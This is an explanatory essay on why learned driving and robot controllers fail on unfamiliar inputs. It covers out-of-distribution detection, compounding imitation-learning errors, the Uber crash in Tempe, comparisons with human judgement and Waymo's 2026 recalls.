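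Variety can also do harm if the images do not make clear which action each scene requires. In one simulated test, Chen and colleagues mirrored the training scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the standard tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. The problem is nearly the same as when a network is trained on some drivers who steer left around a tree and others who steer right around it.

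### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A robot could avoid many of these failures if it detected unfamiliar inputs and handed control to a simpler system. An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a common version that treats low classifier confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

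The drift towards a constant answer helps to explain why low confidence can be a sign of unfamiliar input. With ten equally common classes, the probabilities drift towards 10 percent each, so confidence falls. But the braking network's constant answer is a 98 percent probability of a clear road, so a detector that relies on low confidence would miss the lorry.

Other detectors measure the strength of the signals inside the network, which tends to fall for unfamiliar inputs. Developers can also train a separate generative model to estimate how likely an image is under the training distribution. However, Hein and colleagues cite studies in which such models rated images from outside that distribution as highly likely.

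A far shift, such as an image of random noise, is easier to detect than a near one, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve, and the scores of unfamiliar images follow the same curve moved up by five standard deviations for a far shift or one for a near shift. The near-shift scores then overlap much more with the familiar ones.

| Familiar images that trigger an alarm | Far shifts detected | Near shifts detected |
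|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2% |

At 25 frames per second, even the stricter threshold produces a false alarm every 40 seconds on average if the frames are independent. A car could require several alarms in a row before responding, but that delays its response, and successive frames often share the same error.

How strange an input is also doesn't reliably predict whether a network will fail. Swapping two familiar objects on a table may hardly affect an image detector's score but causes many robot controllers to fail, while new lighting can change every pixel without doing much harm.

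Detecting unfamiliar input also has theoretical limits. A detector usually learns only from familiar examples, which do not show what kind of unfamiliar input will occur, and a detector that works for one kind can fail for another. If the same image can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source, no score can separate the two. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that learning a reliable detector is impossible in several settings, but gives conditions under which it is possible.

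*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) says that detection works reasonably well in practice despite pessimistic results about its learnability. The paper distinguishes uniform learnability, where the same number of examples must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the case. Several problems that are impossible to learn uniformly can be learned non-uniformly. This offers developers limited reassurance, because the number of examples needed may depend on facts they do not know.

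### Does broad pretraining move the edge?

Detectors may matter less as models train on more of the world, because fewer situations will be unfamiliar. Scores from two Physical Intelligence models offer some support. On the LIBERO-Plus tests, *Faster-WAM* lists 53.6 percent for π0 and 85.7 percent for the newer π0.5. The scores are 13.8 and 75.4 percent with camera changes, and 6.0 and 77.5 percent with changes to the arm's starting pose. Zhou and colleagues credit π0.5's advantage in their own tests to a larger design and more diverse training data, but nobody varied the data alone to measure its effect. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a model can reach 87.8 percent without large-scale robot pretraining, although large changes of viewpoint and layout remained difficult.

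The improvement is much smaller when the correct action changes. On tests that swap objects or change the task, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) lists 0.3 percent for π0, 11.0 percent for π0.5 and 45.0 percent for its own controller. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares π0.5 with a reasoning model trained to control a robot. Both received their task training on LIBERO. The table gives their success rates in percent.

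| Change | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Object's appearance changed | 96.0 | 60.2 |
| Objects swapped | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| Task changed | 0.75 | 57.4 |

The π0.5 figures for the last two rows may be too low. Chen and colleagues corrected how the benchmark passes instructions to the model, and measured averages of about 27 percent with swapped objects and 26 percent with changed tasks. *RageVLA* (2026) also warns that the benchmark's released code contains two different position tests, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

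However, the reasoning model's results are much more even than π0.5's. In the terms Lenat and Feigenbaum used for expert systems, it has a lower plateau but a gentler slope at the edge. The changes reduced its success by 7 to 15 points in every group of tasks, so a large part of its failure rate on the changed tasks was already present on the standard ones.

Some changes still cause controllers that perform well in training to fail. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes policies that had learned to put a book in a caddy. When the researchers replaced the book with a different kind of object, the success rate fell to nearly zero and stayed there after further training by trial and error. They concluded that the robot needed new demonstrations or practice with the new object, because the object's size, shape and weight required movements the policy had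 never learned.

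## What a feedback loop does with a sudden change in output

The robot tests on LIBERO ran each task from start to finish, so they included the consequences of every wrong movement. Developers can test a driving or robot network more easily by comparing its answers with a human's on recorded images. This can make an error look much smaller than it is in use, because the human was in control during the recording and the network's answer to one image doesn't affect the next.

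Suppose a network's steering command differs from the human driver's in one frame out of 1,000. On the road, one wrong command can take the car closer to the kerb than the human ever drove, and the network's error rate may be far higher there.

### Errors that grow with the square of time

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let e be the network's average error rate on situations the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps. Until its first mistake, the network meets exactly the situations the expert would have met, so its chance of a first mistake at any step is no higher than its error rate on the expert's data. In the worst case, it never returns to familiar situations and gets every remaining step wrong. If the error rate is the same at every step, the expected number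 of mistakes is at most

e·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e·T(T + 1)/2

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this is about 5. If errors did not compound, we would expect only e·T = 0.1.

The total can be twice as high if the errors come early. Suppose the network gets the first step wrong in 10 percent of runs but makes no errors at later steps on the expert's data. Its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001. But one run in ten goes wrong from the start and contains 100 mistakes, so the average over all runs is 10. This equals the general bound, e·T², and is 100 times the number expected from the test score. At 25 decisions per second, the 100 steps take four seconds.

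Some tasks come close to this worst case. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each answer as the input for the next. Their formula matches a task in which a wrong answer stays wrong until a second error reverses it. For the same e and T, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes.

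### Corrections on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers first train a policy on a recording of an expert driving. The policy then drives, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. Developers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat. The data now include a car drifting towards the kerb, with the steering that brings it back.

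How much this helps depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy has an error rate of e on the situations it reaches itself, its expected extra loss over T steps is at most u·T·e. When an expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, so the extra loss grows at most linearly with T. With u = 3 and e = 0.001, the bound for 100 steps is 0.3 instead of 10.

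If a mistake cannot be corrected, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. The guarantee also holds only if a policy fits all the collected data well and the number of training rounds grows roughly in proportion to T.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. The proof constructs tasks with states the learner has never seen, where it has no information about what any action will lead to and cannot recover. DAgger's linear growth therefore depends on the task as well as the algorithm.

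### When feedback corrects an error and when it magnifies it

Counting mistakes makes sense for a choice such as "brake" or "don't brake". A steering angle is continuous, so a network almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. If every mismatch counted as a mistake, the network's error rate would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. We need to know instead how the size of an error changes from one step to the next.

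Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step, the controller removes a share g of this offset, and an inaccuracy in the network adds a fixed amount d:

new x = (1 − g)·x + d

The table shows what happens to a car that starts in the centre, with d = 1 centimetre.

| Share of the offset removed per step | Offset after 100 steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −5% (steers slightly the wrong way) | 26 m | Grows exponentially |
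| 0% | 1 m | Grows steadily |
| 20% | 5 cm | Settles |
| 150% | 0.7 cm | Overshoots, but the swings die out |
| 205% | 64 cm | Overshoots, and the swings grow |

The network has the same inaccuracy in every row. With a 20 percent correction, the offset from this inaccuracy never exceeds d/g, or 5 centimetres. If one bad frame moves the car 10 centimetres off centre, the loop reduces the extra offset to about 1 centimetre within ten steps.

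The correction does not have to be precise either, since any share between 0 and 200 percent keeps the offset bounded. A similar tolerance exists in more complicated systems. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (Mestres, Cortés and Sontag, 2025) discusses controllers that stabilise a system as long as their output satisfies a certain inequality in every state. Many outputs can satisfy it, so a network can be somewhat inaccurate and still meet the condition. But an ordinary trained network may still violate the inequality in some states.

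Feedback therefore reduces an error only if the correction is in the right direction, is not too strong and takes effect before the car hits something. The network must also keep correcting in the right direction wherever its errors take the car. A policy that has learned from careful drivers may remove 20 percent of a 10-centimetre offset but steer the wrong way at one metre, where it has no examples, and so make the larger error worse.

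Imitation can produce corrections in the wrong direction even in systems that look harmless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study systems that recover from disturbances by themselves, with an expert whose actions are smooth and deterministic. They prove that an imitator whose actions are also smooth and deterministic can still make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task.

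The proof pairs two systems with two experts. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't work out from the demonstrations which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. Any policy that does imitate the expert destabilises one of the systems, and small errors then compound.

In a simulation of such a system, a policy trained on squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight planned actions before observing the system again, a practice called action chunking. Random commands, or no commands at all, caused larger errors at first, but the system damped these by itself, and both eventually outperformed every learned policy.

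The theorem does not cover policies that plan several actions at once or use randomness in more complex ways, which may partly explain why such policies are popular in robotics. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system can be unstable by itself, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth. Ordinary imitation works, however, if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and the expert's own actions stabilise the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that developers should change how the robot carries out its actions and how they collect data, since changing the learning procedure is not enough. These negative results do not apply to DAgger because it collects new answers from the expert during training.

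### Rapid alternation in learned controllers

The last row of the table describes an oscillation. The controller reacts so strongly to an offset that it creates a larger one on the other side. This is more likely if the controller is steep or if there is a delay, because a delayed command responds to an offset that has already changed.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning can also alternate rapidly because doing so may barely affect their reward. They learn by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward, for example for keeping a robot close to a target. Suppose a controller pushes a 10-kilogram robot forwards with 10 newtons for a hundredth of a second, then backwards with the same force for the next hundredth, and keeps repeating this. Once the average velocity is zero, the robot moves back and forth by only 0.025 millimetres. A reward based on position is then practically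 the same as for a robot standing still, so training does little to remove the alternation.

The motor is affected much more than the reward. In a typical electric motor, torque is proportional to current, and the heat in the windings is proportional to the square of the current. A joint that needs 10 percent of the motor's maximum torque can get it from a steady command, or on average from commands that alternate between 100 percent and −80 percent. If the current follows the commands, the alternating version produces (1² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.82 units of heat instead of 0.1² = 0.01, or 82 times as much. Each reversal also wears the gears, because their teeth cross the small gap between them and make contact on the other side. A simulator that leaves out heat and gear wear won't show either problem. To reduce the switching, developers can penalise changes in the command during training, or use hysteresis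 if the policy chooses between separate actions.

NASA met a related problem in flight with a different kind of learning, in which a neural network adjusted itself while the aircraft was flying. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test flights, made in a modified F-15B fighter between 2006 and 2008. In tests of structural damage, the network improved pitch control. In tests of faulty control surfaces, the results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations, in which a pilot's own corrections help keep the aircraft rolling from side to side.

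The original design's gain was too high, so it reacted too strongly to errors. Engineers changed the network's inputs and added dead zones, which are ranges of small error where the network stops adapting. By 2009 the results had improved considerably. Emami and colleagues warn that fast learning can raise the gain until a controller pushes its actuators to their limits or excites motions missing from the design model. The F-15B also had a human pilot in the control loop, so the network may not have been the only cause of the oscillations.

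### The crash in Tempe

Repeated measurements can also correct a perception system's errors. If a car's software mislabels an object in one frame, it can recover in later frames, provided that it keeps a record of where the object has been. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 discarded that record each time the label changed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

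The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour at night. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used the object's previous positions and a goal typical of its label to predict its path. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

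| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
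| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; a warning sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 63 kilometres per hour. The software had detected her when she was about 107 metres away, but it never labelled her as a pedestrian.

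Classifiers of this kind normally learn from examples, so the changing label probably came from a learned part of the system. The rules that turned it into a wrong prediction look like ordinary hand-written ones. Each time the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object with no history. She was moving across the road whatever the label, and a few stored positions would have shown her speed and direction.

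A steadier label might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for a short history to be used, but the software still predicted that she would move along the lane. It also assigned no typical goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from her measured speed if it consistently labelled her as a pedestrian. The situation was foreseeable, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had reported pedestrians occasionally crossing between junctions.

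According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

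Under this rule, a slightly greater need for braking could abruptly reduce the braking applied. Leaving aside the second limit, the software braked immediately for a hazard that required 6.9 m/s² of braking, but did not brake for the first second if the hazard required 7.1 m/s². If the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits after that delay, the software slowed it only gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

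Removing the delay alone would probably have made only a modest difference. At the permitted rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 m/s², and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Most of the available time had already passed because the software had failed to predict her path.

The operator was supposed to intervene in such cases, but she was streaming a video on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time.

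Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the Volvo braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

After the crash, Uber kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and removed the braking delay. It also raised the limit on how fast braking could change to 20 m/s² per second and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software and reported that it identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version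 also contained other changes, so the simulation does not show which changes would have been enough to save her.

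## How human judgement behaves at the edge, and how robotaxis compare

A driver who sees a dark shape crossing the road at night can slow down before working out what it is. Uber's software in Tempe predicted where the woman was going partly from the label it gave her, so its prediction changed when the label did. Contrasts like this lead people to call human judgement approximate and software brittle. Human judgement can be called approximate in the fairly exact sense that people apply many categories by degree, shift their choices gradually as the evidence changes, and take longer over harder cases. They can also slow down, ask someone or commit themselves only partly.

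### Cups, bowls and leeches

For *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973), the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of containers of different widths and asked them to name each one. As the containers got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but no single width separated the two answers. When he asked people to imagine the container holding mashed potatoes, they switched to "bowl" at narrower widths.

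A group's average answer can change smoothly even if each person has a sharp boundary, as long as those boundaries are in slightly different places. One way to find out whether individual judgements are sharp or gradual is to ask the same people twice. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) did this in *Natural Categories* with 30 people, a month apart.

| Question | Yes | No | Changed their answer a month later |
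|---|---|---|---|
| Is a stroke a disease? | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Is a pumpkin a fruit? | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Is a leech an insect? | 13 | 17 | 3 |

If everyone had answered at random, about 15 people would have changed their answer to each question. The number for strokes was not far from that, so many people were probably unsure. The group was just as divided over leeches, but nearly everyone gave the same answer both times, so most people had a firm view and disagreed with each other.

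### The psychometric curve

To study one person's judgement, psychologists present stimuli of different strengths, such as faint patches of light, many times over. They record how often the person says "yes, I see it" at each strength. The resulting graph, the psychometric curve, is usually S-shaped, and a common formula for it is

P(yes) = Φ((s − c)/σ)

Here s is the strength of the stimulus, c is the strength at which the person says yes half the time, and σ sets how gradually the curve rises. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

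The formula follows from a simple model in which the nervous system registers s plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the person says yes whenever the result is above c. The model has a hard threshold like the braking controller's, and the gradual rise comes entirely from the random error. The table compares the model and the controller for c = 0.5 and σ = 0.1.

| Strength or score | Threshold controller: braking | Human observer: chance of "yes" |
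|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 46% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 54% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 98% |

The last column resembles the gentle braking curve with k = 4, but its percentages show how often the observer says "yes". At 0.51, the gentle controller always applies 51 percent braking, while the observer says "yes" 54 percent of the time and "no" the rest, so each answer is still all or nothing.

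A hard threshold applied to noisy camera readings would produce the same curve if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. So gradual choice probabilities alone can't explain why a person might handle a near-tie better than a car does.

### Slower answers and partial commitment

Response time is a more useful difference. In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, the psychologist Roger Ratcliff (1978) modelled a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that drifts until it reaches one of two limits. Let the limits be 1 and −1, let the evidence drift towards the correct one at an average rate v per second, and let the noise have a variance of 1 per second. The standard results are

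chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v))

average decision time = tanh(v) / v seconds

With strong evidence (v = 3), the answer is right 99.8 percent of the time and takes 0.33 seconds on average. With v = 1, accuracy falls to 88 percent and the average time rises to 0.76 seconds. When the evidence is perfectly balanced, accuracy is 50 percent and the average time is one second.

The delay is a warning, because a person can notice that a decision is taking too long and do something else. An ordinary image classifier performs the same calculation for every image, so it takes as long on an easy one as on a near-tie. Reasoning models are a partial exception, since they can write out more steps for harder problems. Buridan's principle still applies to people, because very long decisions become exponentially rarer but no deadline covers all of them.

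A driver who lifts off the accelerator gains time to choose between stopping and going on. This works because the action in between is safe, as it is when a driver slows down in front of Lamport's tree.

### People and networks on the same images

Testing whether people's accuracy degrades more gracefully than networks' requires showing both the same images. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme, Rauber and colleagues (2018) degraded pictures in 12 ways, such as lowering the contrast or adding noise, and gave them to people and three well-known networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. They were more accurate than the networks under nearly every kind of degradation, and the gap generally widened as the pictures got worse.

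Networks trained on one type of distortion did better than people on that type. To a person, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did poorly on uniform noise.

The gap in accuracy has since closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 collections of unusual images, using about 85,000 human answers. The best models, which had generally trained on far more images than the older networks, were more accurate than people on most of the collections. The people again saw each image only briefly, so the result does not cover people who have time to look again.

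Equal accuracy can hide different mistakes. Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 percent of images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64 percent and both be wrong on 4 percent, which makes 68 percent agreement by chance. Researchers measure error consistency as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 84 percent of images, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more overlap than chance. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found that networks with different designs shared many of their errors, while the overlap between networks and people was little above chance. The 2021 comparison still found a substantial gap, although the gap narrowed in many cases as the training data grew. A network as accurate as people may therefore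 still fail on images that people find easy, and onlookers are most likely to call those failures bizarre.

Neural networks used to rely on texture far more than people do when recognising objects, but this difference has almost disappeared. In 2018, researchers showed a standard network pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the network chose one of the two objects, it went by shape about 22 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported 87 percent for a network of that size, and *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported 99 percent for an image generator used as a classifier.

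### Training on human doubt

Ordinary labels give each image a single right answer, which leaves out human uncertainty. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images from 2,571 people, or about 51 per image. They then trained networks on this dataset, CIFAR-10H, using the share of people who chose each class instead of a single label.

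This reduces the pressure towards steepness. Suppose 70 percent of people call a blurry picture a cat and 30 percent call it a dog. If "cat" is the only right answer, raising the network's probability for "cat" from 70 to 99 percent reduces its error from 0.36 to 0.01. If the target is the human shares, the same change raises the error from 0.61 to 1.39, and the error is lowest at 70 percent. Networks trained on human shares did better on images from other collections and resisted adversarial attacks better than networks trained on ordinary labels.

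The shares combine answers from different people, so the 70 percent does not show whether individuals hesitated. As with the leeches, it could come from two groups who were certain of different answers. This may not matter much for training, since hesitation and disagreement both discourage extreme confidence.

### Altered images can mislead people too

Image alterations that fool networks can also mislead people, although people do not normally notice the tiny ones. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool a group of networks, then showed the pictures to people for about 70 milliseconds. People choosing between two classes picked the wrong one more often when the pictures had been altered. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit for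 CIFAR-10, and many were visible on a longer look.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps, but nobody mistook a vase for a cat.

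Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Alterations designed with ordinary networks barely affected people, but alterations designed with adversarially trained networks changed which object many people reported seeing, even though they were still fairly small. Human vision therefore has steep regions too, and earlier attacks may have missed them because they were designed with networks too unlike human vision.

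### Human cliffs

Human judgement can change abruptly at a threshold even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020) showed in *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* that doctors in the United States treat heart attack patients differently on either side of their eightieth birthday. Among patients admitted in the two weeks before they turned 80, 7.0 percent had bypass surgery, compared with 5.3 percent of those admitted in the two weeks after. Such a small difference in age cannot change the risks of surgery enough to explain the drop. The likely explanation is that doctors think of a 79-year-old as a patient in their seventies and an 80-year-old as one in their eighties.

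Age varies continuously, but the record gives it in whole years, much as a computer stores a measurement in digits. The totals do not show how individual doctors behaved. A few may have applied a strict cut-off while the rest ignored the birthday, or many may have become slightly more reluctant.

A driver approaching a yellow traffic light can either stop or keep going. Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) worked out when each is possible in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*. A car at speed v needs a distance of v·t + v²/(2a) to stop, where t is the driver's reaction time and a is a comfortable braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with t = 1 second and a = 3 m/s², this is 87 metres. If the light stays yellow for four seconds, a car at that speed covers only 80 metres before the light turns red. A driver who is 83 metres from the line when it turns yellow can therefore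 neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time at that speed.

A slightly longer yellow light removes that trap, but drivers still have to choose whether to stop. Traffic engineers define an indecision zone, which starts where 90 percent of drivers would stop and ends where only 10 percent would. It typically runs from about 5.5 to 2.5 seconds' travel from the stop line. A logistic curve through those two points gives the following shares.

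| Travel time to the line | Drivers who stop |
|---|---|
| 5.5 seconds | 90% |
| 5 seconds | 81% |
| 4 seconds | 50% |
| 3 seconds | 19% |
| 2.5 seconds | 10% |

The curve is smooth across drivers, but each driver either stops or goes, and driving through the junction at half speed would be worse than either. The smoothness is part of the danger, because drivers who switch at different distances are harder to predict than drivers who all switch at the same one. If a driver four seconds from the line is followed by one five seconds from it, the first has a 50 percent chance of stopping and the second has a 19 percent chance of intending to go. If they choose independently, the second driver is heading for the back of a stopping car about 9 percent of the time, and has to notice its brake lights.

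### Slowing down for a flood

Safety defect reports from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provide a recent record of software at the edge of its abilities. Manufacturers in the United States file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency publishes them, but Waymo wrote the descriptions in its own reports.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

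The car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing down is not a safe substitute for stopping when the water is deep, though it is often a sensible reaction to doubt. People make this mistake too. The National Weather Service warns that more than half of US flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. As an interim remedy, it narrowed their operational domain, the conditions under which it declares the cars fit to operate. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

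### Construction zones, before and after a fix

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

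A human driver in doubt would slow down, but passenger Elliot Slade told reporters that his Waymo sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. One frightened passenger's memory is weak evidence about speed, but the recall report also describes driving "at speed".

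The repair resembled human caution in two ways. According to the July amendment to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the new software slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and Waymo gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. The update also improved recognition of the zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

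*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The recall documents list three more incidents on 9 November, when cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision or injury.

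These counts do not show whether the June repair made the cars better or worse, because the fleet had grown by 16 percent by November and the reports give no freeway mileage from which to calculate a rate. But the repair for one set of construction zones did not cover every later zone, much as the networks that learned one type of image noise failed on another.

### The police roadblock

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind police running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, for example while workers clear debris. The Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the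 car to force it to slow down.

Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He did not need to know the manoeuvre's name or purpose, because following slowly was safe regardless. We can't tell from one driver's story how often people get this right, but a traffic break would hardly work if many drivers responded as the Waymo did.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing the traffic break and an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The ban will last until the company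 shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy yet. The second concerned people directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the software update for it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. If the car's software lost the instruction when the officer disappeared from view, it had a weakness similar to that of the Tempe software, which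 lost a pedestrian's history when her label changed. The published accounts do not confirm that this happened.

### What the recall reports leave out

A modern robotaxi combines learned networks with hand-written rules, and the public record rarely shows which part failed. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank in both the May and June reports.

The June report attributes the construction-zone events to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. A car that recognised the zone but gave it too little weight made a bad choice between options, though a programmer could have set those priorities or a network could have learned them. If the car didn't recognise the zone, it may have met a layout unlike its training data.

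NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report's description of the defect mentions features that Waymo designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles. This suggests that a deliberate design choice contributed, but the report doesn't explain how Waymo implemented it. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it was investigating had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

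### One fleet, one set of boundaries

Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the same area on the same day, and five did so in Phoenix on another day. Human drivers sometimes enter construction zones too, and may follow each other in. But they differ in eyesight, experience and caution, so a confusing row of cones will usually mislead only some of them.

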